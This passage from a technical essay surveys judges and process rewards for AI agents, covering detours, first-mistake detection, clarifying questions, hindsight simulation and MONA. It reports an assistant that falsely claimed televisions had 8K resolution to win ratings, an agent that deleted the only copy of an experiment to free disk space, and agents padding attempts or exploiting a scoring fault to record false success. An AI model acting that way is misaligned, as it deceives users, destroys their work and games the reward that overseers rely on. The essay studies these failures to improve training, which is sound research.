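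In one experiment, Yao and colleagues took one attempt by the model Nemotron 3 Ultra at each of the 500 tasks and scored it after every ten steps. The mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the attempts and their outcomes were the same. The model solves about 59 percent of these tasks. When the scores were treated as probabilities of success, the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.755 to 3.514. Always answering 50 percent would give a loss of 0.69, and a loss of 3.5 means that the judge gave many failing attempts a score very close to 1.

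On average, ten more steps added almost 0.05 to the score. Like the robot judges that track elapsed time, this judge would often approve both necessary and wasted detours. If a designer used the change in score as a reward, the agent could earn more by prolonging its work. Yao and colleagues conclude that the method isn't suitable as a general process reward.

The same kind of judge works better when it compares attempts side by side at the same step, since a preference for long runs then affects them all equally. Nemotron solved 67.6 percent of the tasks when the judge guided a search among eight continuations at a time, for up to 60 steps. Choosing at random among eight attempts solved 58.6 percent, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 76.2 percent.

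After every 20 steps, the judge also compares each continuation with the attempt it grew from, and the search stops extending any that look worse. On a sample of 100 tasks, this rule raised Nemotron's average success rate from 65.5 to 67.0 percent but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 76.0 to 74.8 percent. Yao and colleagues explain that Qwen usually finishes within two or three rounds, so the search rarely returns to a branch it has dropped. Both differences amount to one or two tasks. The comparison also misses short detours, because an agent can break some code and repair it within the same 20 steps.

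Yao and colleagues noticed that agents often recover from opening the wrong file but rarely abandon a wrong theory of what caused the bug. This makes it easier to predict early whether an attempt will succeed, because one that starts with the wrong theory usually fails. A judge that has learned this pattern could underrate a better agent that starts with a wrong theory but later abandons it.

The study also tested a progress score based on the correct repair, measuring the share of the files changed in that repair that the agent had opened so far. The score's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, peaked at 0.608, where 0.5 is guessing. Agents often opened the right files and still wrote a repair that didn't work. Opening the right files is therefore weak evidence that a coding attempt will succeed, even when the judge knows which files those are.

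### Finding the first mistake

Testing whether a judge can find mistakes requires a rule for what counts as one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, call a step an error only if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes something, as opposed to merely reading information.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, not in hindsight.
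- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Opening a page to rule it out never counts as an error under this rule, because the agent is only reading. Walking to the locked door isn't an error if the agent couldn't have known that it was locked, and fetching the key isn't one because it keeps the agent on a path to the goal. This last condition must mean that an error takes the agent off the path it was on, even if other paths to the goal remain. Otherwise the rule would exclude every mistake that an agent can repair, and Rahman and colleagues count such mistakes, since agents in their data went on to solve the task after a first mistake in 30.5 percent of runs.

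Annotators marked the first mistake in agent runs from software engineering, computer tasks in a terminal, and biological data analysis. Two people working independently agreed well on its location, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Six leading models then tried to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8 percent on software runs and 32.3 percent on terminal runs, and accuracy fell further on longer runs. The runs averaged about 30 steps, so a random guess would be right 3 or 4 percent of the time. The models have some ability to find the first mistake, but deleting or penalising the step they named would usually target the wrong one.

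Some of the models flagged too many correct steps and others missed real mistakes. The accuracy figures combine all wrong answers, so they don't show how often a judge flagged a necessary detour as the first mistake.

Training helped more than model size. Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled steps, located mistakes better than all six. When it chose the best of several attempts, success rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on terminal tasks, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on software tasks, and from 50.1 to 53.2 percent on biology tasks, which were not in its training data. These results don't isolate the effect of judging by the evidence available at the time, which would require comparing Scout with a second model trained on labels made in hindsight.

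### Rubrics that penalise detours and rubrics that allow them

Some designers instruct the judge to give detours lower scores. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 gives an attempt 2 points if it completes the task efficiently, 1 if it completes it with redundant steps or drift, and 0 if it fails. The stated aim is to avoid unnecessary detours, so a necessary detour shouldn't lower the score if the judge recognises that it is necessary.

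If the judge wrongly marked down every success, the harm would be limited, because the training compares attempts at the same task and successes would still score higher than failures. Judging in hindsight can do more damage. The agent in the earlier example thinks the key is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 6, and does better on average by looking in cell 3 first. When the key is in cell 6, looking in cell 3 seems redundant and the attempt gets 1 point instead of 2. If the agent goes to cell 6 first, it gets 2 points when the key is there and 1 when it has to turn back. Both plans average 1.5 points, so the rubric no longer favours the better one.

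Models trained with *PilotRL* outperformed those trained with a simpler method, but both methods used the same penalty for redundancy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty helped. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environment and graded the final tests, partly on efficiency. This is clearly the overlap between training and evaluation that Chen and colleagues warned about.

The phone agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) learns from a formula that also penalises long routes:

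$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

Here $N_{\text{nec}}$ is the number of subgoals the judge labels necessary, $N_{\text{done}}$ is how many of them the agent reached, and $T$ is the number of steps. In the corridor, with the key and the goal as subgoals, the best route scores 0.58 and the route that visits the door first scores 0.56. An agent that walks to the door and stops after two steps reaches neither subgoal but still scores 0.50, because its attempt is so short. The formula suits phone tasks better, where a single tap may complete a subgoal. The judge also rates each action +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it took the task off course. Because the judge is given the whole attempt before rating it, it can rate fetching the key as necessary, but it may rate a sensible look as useless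 if the agent found nothing useful.

In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), judges grade a plan against the task's requirements rather than by how close it is to the best plan. They don't count a departure from the reference plan as a logic error if the alternative is feasible and respects the constraints. This avoids penalizing necessary detours, but a plan to visit a locked door before fetching the key is also feasible and could get full marks.

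Comparing attempts is another way to find wasted steps. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and had it identify the steps where the failure began. A necessary detour occurs in every successful attempt, so a judge comparing the two should rarely blame it for the failure. A sensible look that found nothing is more likely to be wrongly blamed, because the successful agent may have succeeded without it by luck.

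The table shows what each rule implies for three kinds of step, assuming that the judge applies it as written:

| Rule | Necessary detour | Sensible look that finds nothing | Wasted detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | no penalty | penalty in hindsight | penalty |
| *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, step ratings | +1 | 0 | 0 or −1 |
| Sun and colleagues | no penalty | no penalty | no penalty if the plan works |
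| Rahman and colleagues | no error | no error | error if the agent could have known |
| Contrast with a success | rarely marked | sometimes marked | often marked |

Only Rahman and colleagues' rule separates the last two columns by what the agent knew. This rule is hard to apply because the judge has to work out what the agent knew at every step.

Several rubrics for coding agents explicitly reward exploration. For failed attempts, the rubric in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers whether the agent gathered useful evidence, ran checks that reduced uncertainty, and failed in a way that was informative and recoverable. The rubric in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes diagnosing and reproducing the fault as one of its three dimensions. A judge using either rubric can reward the failing test described at the start of this section, even though the pass rate fell.

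A listed criterion may still receive little weight. Yao and colleagues describe reproducing a failure as a strong sign of later success, but across the 1,891 criteria their method generated, reproduction before editing received 0.65 percent of the total weight, compared with 18.07 percent for the correctness of the edit. Criteria can also conflict. A rubric that *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) uses for comparison has an efficiency criterion that penalizes redundant exploration and repeated reading of files, and a grounding criterion that rewards edits based on what the agent has observed. An agent that rereads a file to check a detail may lose points for efficiency and gain them for grounding.

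### Backtracking in written reasoning

When a model reasons in text, a detour often takes the form of a correction. Suppose a model has to decide whether 91 is prime and would succeed 90 percent of the time from the start. It makes a false claim, which lowers its chance to 50 percent, and then notices the gap. The table shows three ways to label its steps:

| Step | Correctness, up to the first error | Correctness, every step | Change in chance of success |
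|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91 | correct | correct | 0 |
| So 91 is prime | wrong | wrong | −40 points |
| But 7 is still untested | no label | correct | +45 points |
| 7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime | no label | correct | +5 points |

Lightman and colleagues used the first method in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which produced PRM800K. Their labellers stopped at the first wrong step, and their model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If it gives the false claim a 5 percent chance of being correct, the whole solution can't score above 5 percent, even though the final answer is right. This is reasonable for short solutions in which an early error usually ruins the answer. According to *trajectory-judge* (2026), step-level feedback has trained better verifiers in mathematics than feedback on final answers alone.

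Models that check and revise their own work violate the assumption behind these labels. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also labelling the steps after a mistake, separating those that build on the error from those that correct it. A judge trained this way can penalise the claim that 91 is prime and still credit the correction. Labelling the later steps takes more care than stopping at the first mistake, because many of them do inherit the error. In the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

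The third method measures the value of an agent's step instead of its correctness. AgentPRM, which Sanjiban Choudhury introduced in 2025, estimates this value with Monte Carlo continuations. (It shares its name with the model that combines promise and progress.) The change in value credits the correction without a special label for backtracking. But the estimate depends on which solver continues from the step. If the solver never rechecks its work, the false claim would reduce the chance of success to zero, and the decision to test 7 would receive far more credit.

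Some versions of this method also turn the estimate into a yes or no, counting a step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer. With eight continuations that each succeed half the time, the false claim that 91 is prime would count as good 99.6 percent of the time. Such labels miss more of a model's mistakes when the model is better at correcting itself. Yao and colleagues add that running the continuations is impractical for long coding tasks.

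Two recent methods could discourage useful backtracking. In *ExpRL* (2026), the judge extracts two to six checkpoints from a reference solution and scores each step from 1 to 5 by whether it moves toward them. If the reference starts by factoring 91 as 7 × 13, ruling out 2, 3 and 5 may look irrelevant, and a valid but different proof may score badly throughout. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sorts the steps of a solution into useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error. It rewards only useful steps and penalizes the other four kinds. If the judge labels the decision to test 7 as a reversion, the model loses points for the step that led it to the correct answer.

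*SCOPE-RL* limits this harm by applying the labels only to solutions with a correct final answer. A model that left its false claim uncorrected would get the answer wrong and lose the main reward, so correcting it still earns more reward unless the penalties are very large. The labels mainly affect the choice between two correct solutions, favouring the one with fewer turns. This shortens solutions to easy problems but may teach a model to check less on hard ones.

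The opposite policy of rewarding every display of self-correction has little support either. Chen and colleagues' survey cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback. A judge therefore can't assume a revision is right and has to check it.

### Judges that approve too much

A judge that approves everything will never penalise a needed detour, and some language models come close to this. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), an untrained version of Qwen3 called almost every coding attempt correct and caught almost none of the failures. Training on examples made it approve fewer attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of successes it recognised from 67 to 85 percent. The final model still caught only 64 percent of failures and approved the rest. Making a judge more tolerant of detours can easily lead it to approve more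 failures.

Lenient judges also accept steps that look like sensible work. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. Freeing disk space is a plausible step toward building a project, but this deletion was a severe setback, and neither the visible progress nor the final result revealed it.

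*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) gives its judge different instructions for different stages of a coding task, so the judge doesn't require a finished edit from an agent that is still looking for the cause of the problem. Because the judge can rate repetitive or poorly supported work too highly, the method adds a simple score that a program calculates from the agent's recent actions.

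If the designer adds up step scores, an agent can raise its total under an optimistic judge by padding its attempt with extra steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for training computer-use agents, averages the scores instead, so that a longer attempt doesn't score higher just for its length. This reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it, because easy steps that score above the average still raise it. If ten steps average 0.6 and the agent adds ten easy ones that score 0.9 each, the sum rises from 6 to 15 and the average rises to 0.75. Averaging can also penalize necessary detours. If the judge gives the walk to the key low scores, each extra step of it lowers the average.

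### Checking the work instead of the progress

A judge can avoid some of these errors by not estimating progress at all. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to check individual pieces of work, called artifacts, against the task and the recorded evidence. An artifact can be an equation, a citation or a version of a program with a record of its tests. The rules don't predict whether the attempt will succeed.

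For mathematics, the rules check numerical equalities. In the example above, they would credit 7 × 13 = 91 but would not assess the claim that 91 is prime, since it isn't an equality. If a check fails, the failure stays on record even after the agent corrects the mistake, but the corrected version can still earn a reward. Steps with nothing to check are left out of the calculation, so a necessary detour through them isn't penalized. The rewards for artifacts total at most 1 per attempt, which also limits how much an agent can gain by adding true equations.

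Xu and colleagues combine these rewards with one for the final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a small model reached 60.18 percent with the checks and 57.73 percent with ordinary GRPO. The gain is modest, and passing a check shows only that a step has the property tested. For example, an equation can be true but irrelevant to the problem. Abandoning a hopeless line of proof may produce nothing to check, so it earns no reward until a later step produces something the rules can check.

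## Letting the judge see further

A clarifying question also produces nothing to check when the agent asks it. Suppose a user asks a language model who won last year's football championship, and half the people who ask this mean American football while the other half mean soccer. A model that picks one sport answers half of them correctly. If it first asks "Which sport?", it answers nobody on that turn but may answer 90 percent of them correctly on the next. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the extra turn subtracts $c$ from the value to the user, asking is better when $0.9 - c > 0.5$, or $c < 0.4$.

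A judge who sees only the first reply compares a plausible answer with a clarifying question that gives no answer. Asking the question delays the answer to gain information, like the walk to read the code on the wall of cell 0, and the benefit comes after the part the judge sees. A designer can show the judge what followed, simulate what would follow, or have a model continue many times from before the step and from after it and compare the success rates.

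Language models rarely ask such questions unprompted. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed the user's goal or important details from complete requests made to a commercial assistant. Seven models asked a question first in fewer than 11 percent of these cases, and larger models were no more likely to ask. Instructing one model to ask raised its rate from 1.6 to 38.4 percent when the goal was unclear. But the model then also asked questions in response to 42.8 percent of the complete requests, so it needed to learn when a question was worth asking.

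### Labels given after the next turn

Annotators usually rank candidate replies by looking only at the conversation so far. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) propose collecting "double-turn preferences" instead. Each annotator answers the model's question, reads the next reply and only then says whether it gave them what they wanted. The preferred candidate is the one that satisfies the most annotators.

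They tested the idea with simulated annotators built from two datasets. NQ-Open contains real Google queries with answers from up to five people, and AmbigQA adds further answers to the queries its annotators found ambiguous. Each recorded answer represented one user, and a language model given that answer replied to clarifying questions as that user. The researchers trained three small models this way and, for comparison, trained the same models with a reward model based on 3.8 million ordinary single-turn preferences.

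The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, which measure how well the models' answers to 1,960 test questions matched the answers users expected. The models in the two middle columns always asked one question before answering. The last two columns show how much double-turn labels improved the scores over single-turn labels.

| Model | Answers directly | Single-turn labels | Double-turn labels | Gain, ambiguous | Gain, unambiguous |
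|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Training with double-turn labels scored 4 to 5 points higher on every model than the best method that ignored future turns. For Llama 3, that method was training on example questions without preference labels, which scored 31.5. Adding single-turn labels made the model slightly worse.

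The gains were largest on unambiguous questions, which needed no clarification. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that asking helps models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user knew the answer, and its replies could have hinted at it even though the researchers discarded those that contained it. Real people asking a factual question usually can't give such hints, so the gain of 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous questions is a better guide to how much real users would benefit, though hints may have helped there too.

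They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. If a question and a direct answer satisfied the same share of users, the direct answer was preferred. This discourages questions that make no difference but doesn't penalize any others, so a question that helps one user in four is still preferred, even though all four have to reply to it. The resulting Llama 2 model asked a question 56 percent of the time and scored 24.3. Asking equally often but at random would have scored 23.4, so choosing when to ask added less than a point.

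### How many turns to simulate

One extra turn may be enough for a factual question, but writing a document or a program together takes more turns. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward for each reply on the expected result of the conversation that follows. During training, a language model simulates the user for a few more turns. The reward combines the quality of the finished work, a penalty for the amount of text in the conversation, and another model's rating of how engaging the exchange was.

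In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately but assumes the user also wants lower-case letters and no common words such as "the". The other asks what the user prefers. A judge of helpfulness favoured the code. Both replies scored zero on a test of the finished program, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the simulation ran for two or three more turns, the question scored much higher.

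Wu and colleagues compared windows of one, two and three future turns on a document-editing task. Longer windows generally gave better results, but the researchers considered two turns a good balance between this benefit and the extra simulation required.

A model trained with simulated users may learn habits that suit only those users, so the study with real people is more informative. In that study, 201 participants each wrote a document with an assistant's help. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 percent. One participant complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given.

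Simulating a user during every training update is expensive. DialogGRPO, the training method that Zhang, Bao and colleagues propose, instead maps out possible conversations in advance. Each point on the map is a set of facts that the assistant has learned so far. A stronger model that can see the missing facts suggests questions, and a simulated user replies. The reward for a question adds what the assistant learns immediately to what it can expect later:

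$$R = \alpha \min(n, n_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of new facts, and $n_{\max}$ limits how many count. The second term averages over $K$ possible continuations. For each one, $F_1^{(k)}$ measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, $L_k$ is the number of questions asked, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per question.

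Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the user wants a laptop. A question about colour and screen size might produce two facts and an expected later value of 0.5, for a total of 0.7. Asking what the laptop is for might produce one fact and an expected later value of 0.7, for a total of 0.8. A judge who counted only new facts would choose the first question, even though its total is lower.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. Coverage is the F1 score of the final answer, and the last two columns show how many missing facts were recovered per turn.

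| Reward | Coverage, unclear goal | Coverage, details also missing | Facts per turn, unclear goal | Facts per turn, details also missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Without the later value | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Without the immediate gain | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Without the later value, the model collected facts almost as quickly, but its final answers were worse. The full method asked about at least 88 percent of the vague requests and only 5.2 percent of the complete ones.

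### What an extra question costs

CollabLLM was less selective. Its training taught it to ask more useful clarifying questions, but also more unnecessary ones. On a set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, it asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3 percent for the model it was trained from. It answered 72.3 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4 percent.

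*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts both effects in a single score. A conversation earns 1 point if the assistant identifies what the user meant, and loses points for the text the assistant writes and for unhelpful questions. The paper's benchmark, RegretBench, compares a model's score with that of a reference planner, which works directly with the possible meanings and the facts that distinguish them. The planner is strong but not necessarily optimal, so the gap between the two scores only approximates the model's regret against the best possible policy. A normalised regret of 0 means that the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means that it did no better than the best policy that answers immediately.

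| Model | Meaning identified | Questions asked | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout identified the user's meaning as often as GPT-4.1, but its longer conversations offset nearly all the benefit of asking questions. K2-Think asked about three times as many questions as Gemini, but its text cost 33 times as much, so its very low score is due more to wordiness than to poorly chosen questions.

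The simulated users in these tests were cooperative. Ta and colleagues also tried vague users and users who contradicted themselves. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, normalised regret rose from 0.75 with cooperative users to 0.96 with vague ones and 1.00 with contradictory ones, so its questions brought no net benefit with contradictory users. Llama 4 Maverick's regret rose less, from 0.74 to 0.85. The program that interprets the questions can also mistakenly mark a useful one as unhelpful.

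A judge that relies on a simulator inherits the simulator's assumptions about people. In the football example, suppose the extra turn costs 0.3. If every user replies, asking is worth $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, which is better than 0.5 for guessing. If 30 percent of users ignore the question and the model has to guess anyway, asking is worth

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.48$$

and guessing becomes the better choice. A judge with a fully cooperative simulator would still reward the question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulated user always cooperates and that their gains are probably an upper bound.

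### Feedback after the outcome

A short view can also make a harmful reply look good. In a shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant knew product features that the customer could not see. In one case the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A model trained on ratings given at the end of the chat told the customer that two of them did. As training continued, customers' ratings rose while the actual benefit to them fell below zero.

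In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer decides whether to buy, a language model simulates what the customer then discovers, and the judge compares the conversations only after that. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested the trained models with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored the benefit as 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

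| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A designer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

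Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that simulating an outcome removes the assistant's incentive to mislead, even if the simulation is wrong. When a customer has to predict how a purchase will turn out, the assistant can make the prediction rosier by exaggerating. The simulator doesn't use the assistant's claims as input, so exaggerating doesn't make the simulated outcome any better.

This argument addresses deception but doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. If the simulator wrongly gives a television 8K resolution, the judge will reward the assistant for recommending it. Such errors are easy to avoid when the outcome depends on a listed feature, but much harder when a judge has to know whether a change to a program will make it easier to maintain a year later. Liang, Hu and colleagues accept that long processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

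Even a correctly reported outcome may not show what would have happened otherwise. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a suitable television that the assistant had talked them out of buying.

### Measuring the change in the chance of success

Monte Carlo estimation replaces the judge's forecast with a count of successes. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) applies it to mathematical reasoning and has a separate model, called the prover, continue from each step. If success is worth 1, a step's score is its advantage under the prover's policy, which is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before.

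The table shows how much the score depends on the prover, with three possible provers for the football question and no cost for the extra turn:

| Prover | Chance before | After asking | After guessing | Score for asking | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user's reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a reply but never asks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Always asks and uses the reply | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |

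The prover that ignores the reply gives no credit for asking. A model in training that hasn't learned to use replies would do the same if it served as its own prover, just as fetching the key doesn't help an agent that can't open the door. The other two provers give different scores, but both score asking 0.4 higher than guessing.

The prover that never asks may be a worse assistant than the model in training, but that model could still learn to ask from the prover's results. *Rewarding Progress* reports that a weak prover can substantially improve a stronger model, both in theory and in experiments. A prover that can recover from almost any mistake would be less useful, because its chance of success would hardly change from step to step.

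Counting successes also takes many attempts. Suppose the prover succeeds in 8 of 16 continuations before a step and in 12 of 16 after it. The estimated gain is $0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{16} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{16}} \approx 0.17$$

An approximate 95 percent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.57, so 32 continuations are too few to show that the step helped. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 175 continuations from each state. A 50-step attempt has 51 states, counting the start and the end, so it would need almost 9,000 continuations.

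Neighbouring steps also share any error in the estimated value of the state between them. If, by chance, a state looks 0.1 better than it is, the step into it scores 0.1 too high and the next step scores 0.1 too low. These errors cancel over the whole attempt, as in potential-based shaping, but a filter that keeps or removes steps one at a time would act on each of them.

To avoid running continuations for every new step, *Rewarding Progress* trains a verifier to predict how much a step changes the chance of success. Search guided by this verifier was more than 8 percent more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient than search guided by a verifier of final answers. Mathematics suits this method because a model can restart from any line of a solution. In a conversation, nobody can put the same person back in the same state 175 times, so the continuations again depend on a simulated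 user.

### When a longer view doesn't help

The simplest remedy is to show the judge more of what happened. An early test had mixed results. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, asked GPT-3.5 to score unfinished attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld. Its scores had a correlation of 0.133 with human ratings when it was given just the attempt so far, and 0.291 when it was also given the next three steps. For Llama 3 on school mathematics problems, three more steps lowered the correlation from 0.417 to 0.376. Mistakes became easier to recognise as the solution went on, but the scores of correct steps also fell slightly, so some overlapped with the scores of unclear mistakes.

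The two tests used different scoring methods as well as different tasks. GPT-3.5 rated the steps when asked to, while Llama 3's score was the probability it assigned to the text. Both models are far weaker than today's judges.

The content of the extra steps matters as much as their number. In the corridor, the three steps after the first move left take the agent to cell 0, where it picks up the key. A judge who knows what the key is for can now see the reason for the detour, but one who measures distance to the goal sees a loss of 4 instead of 1 and becomes more confident in the wrong verdict.

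Longer records can also be harder to judge. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better attempt in each of 1,171 pairs by agents that use tools. The best judge was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It dropped most for language models that compared two attempts side by side, probably because they had to read twice as much text.

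The size of that drop is uncertain because the lowest figures probably rest on few cases. No single attempt in the benchmark is much longer than 30,000 tokens, so only pairs of unusually long attempts can pass 32,000. When Wang, Hu and colleagues grouped the attempts by number of turns instead, the language-model judges were right 65.8 percent of the time on those with more than 30 turns and 60.2 percent on those with at most five. Having many turns is clearly not a problem in itself, though this doesn't mean that length helps, since the long and short attempts involved different kinds of tasks.

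The judges often rewarded unnecessary tool calls as a sign of effort and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. They also overlooked a safety violation at the end of an attempt if many good steps came before it. Such a judge would approve wasted detours along with necessary ones, and a longer record gives it more good steps to weigh against a serious mistake.

Such judges can still help choose between complete attempts. In a separate test of tool use, the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1 when the best judge picked one of four attempts at each task. Always picking the best attempt would have given 61.5.

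A verdict on a whole attempt is also a poor guide to its parts. Beck (2025), in *SFO*, showed this with a simulated pendulum that a program has to swing upright and balance. Each of the 500 recordings joined, in random order, 300 steps by an expert controller and 300 steps by a controller that drove the pendulum down. GPT-4o judged the images, and the program learned by imitating the steps that passed.

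| What the filter kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 33% |
| Whole recordings that passed | 13% |
| Segments that passed, if the next one also passed | 73% |
| Segments that passed, whatever came next | 13% |

Every recording was half good and half bad, so a filter for whole recordings could not have worked. Beck included it mainly as an illustration. The exact percentages mean little, because each method had only 15 training runs on one toy task. The check on the next segment is more interesting because, of the parts Beck removed, it made the largest difference. It let the judge of a short segment see some of what that segment led to.

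However, that check can only remove data. Suppose a judge that measures distance splits the best route through the corridor into three segments of four steps each. The segment where the agent walks to the key fails, and the success that follows cannot restore it. If the agent had done useful work before heading for the key, the filter would discard that work too, because the segment after it failed.

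Seeing the outcome can also lead a judge to reward luck. In the football example, suppose the extra turn lowers the score by 0.1, so asking scores 0.8 on average and guessing scores 0.5. A judge sees one outcome for each reply and prefers the higher score. The guess wins whenever it is right, which is half the time. It also wins when both replies lead to a wrong answer, which happens another 5 percent of the time, because it doesn't use an extra turn. The judge therefore prefers guessing in 55 percent of comparisons.

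Collecting more of these comparisons doesn't help, because a model trained on them will rate guessing higher. The error comes from turning each pair of outcomes into a preference before averaging. If the judge instead compares the average results for ten users per reply, it prefers asking to guessing about 91 percent of the time. Zhang, Knox and Choi similarly avoid the problem by combining the results for all the simulated users before deciding which reply is better.

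## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A judge who waits for the outcome can credit a detour without understanding it, but can also credit cheating. Suppose cell 0 of the corridor has a fault in the scoring system instead of a key, and an agent that goes there can record a false success. The walk to cell 0 looks the same as the walk to the key, and both are rewarded later. An agent trained to maximise its return can learn either one.

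*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps at all. In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns only from the score for its current step. A judge, called the overseer, includes in that score a forecast of how useful the step will be. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an earlier and more sceptical post, traces the idea through the writer Holden Karnofsky mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

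### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent picks the action $a_i$ that maximises the reward for this step plus everything it expects to collect afterwards:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

Under MONA it maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The sum over future rewards is gone. In practice, the trainer records whole attempts, cuts them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update as if every step were a complete attempt.

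In the corridor, an overseer who knows about the door and the key forecasts −11 after a step left and −13 after a step right. The step penalty brings these to −12 and −14, so the agent goes left. An overseer who thinks the door is open forecasts −5 for left and −3 for right. The totals are then −6 and −4, so the agent goes right. At the door, another push scores −2 and a retreat scores −4, so the agent keeps pushing until the overseer realizes the door is locked.

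Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is optimal if the approval equals the true value of the next state, which is the case of one-step judging with full knowledge of value. They also prove that if the approval is the return a fallible expert would get by taking over after the step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, though it may do no better. For example, an expert who always tries the door before going for the key would need 18 more steps after a step left and 16 after a step right, counting the failed attempt to pass. The agent therefore goes right and copies the expert's wasted trip to the door.

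### Approval and reward

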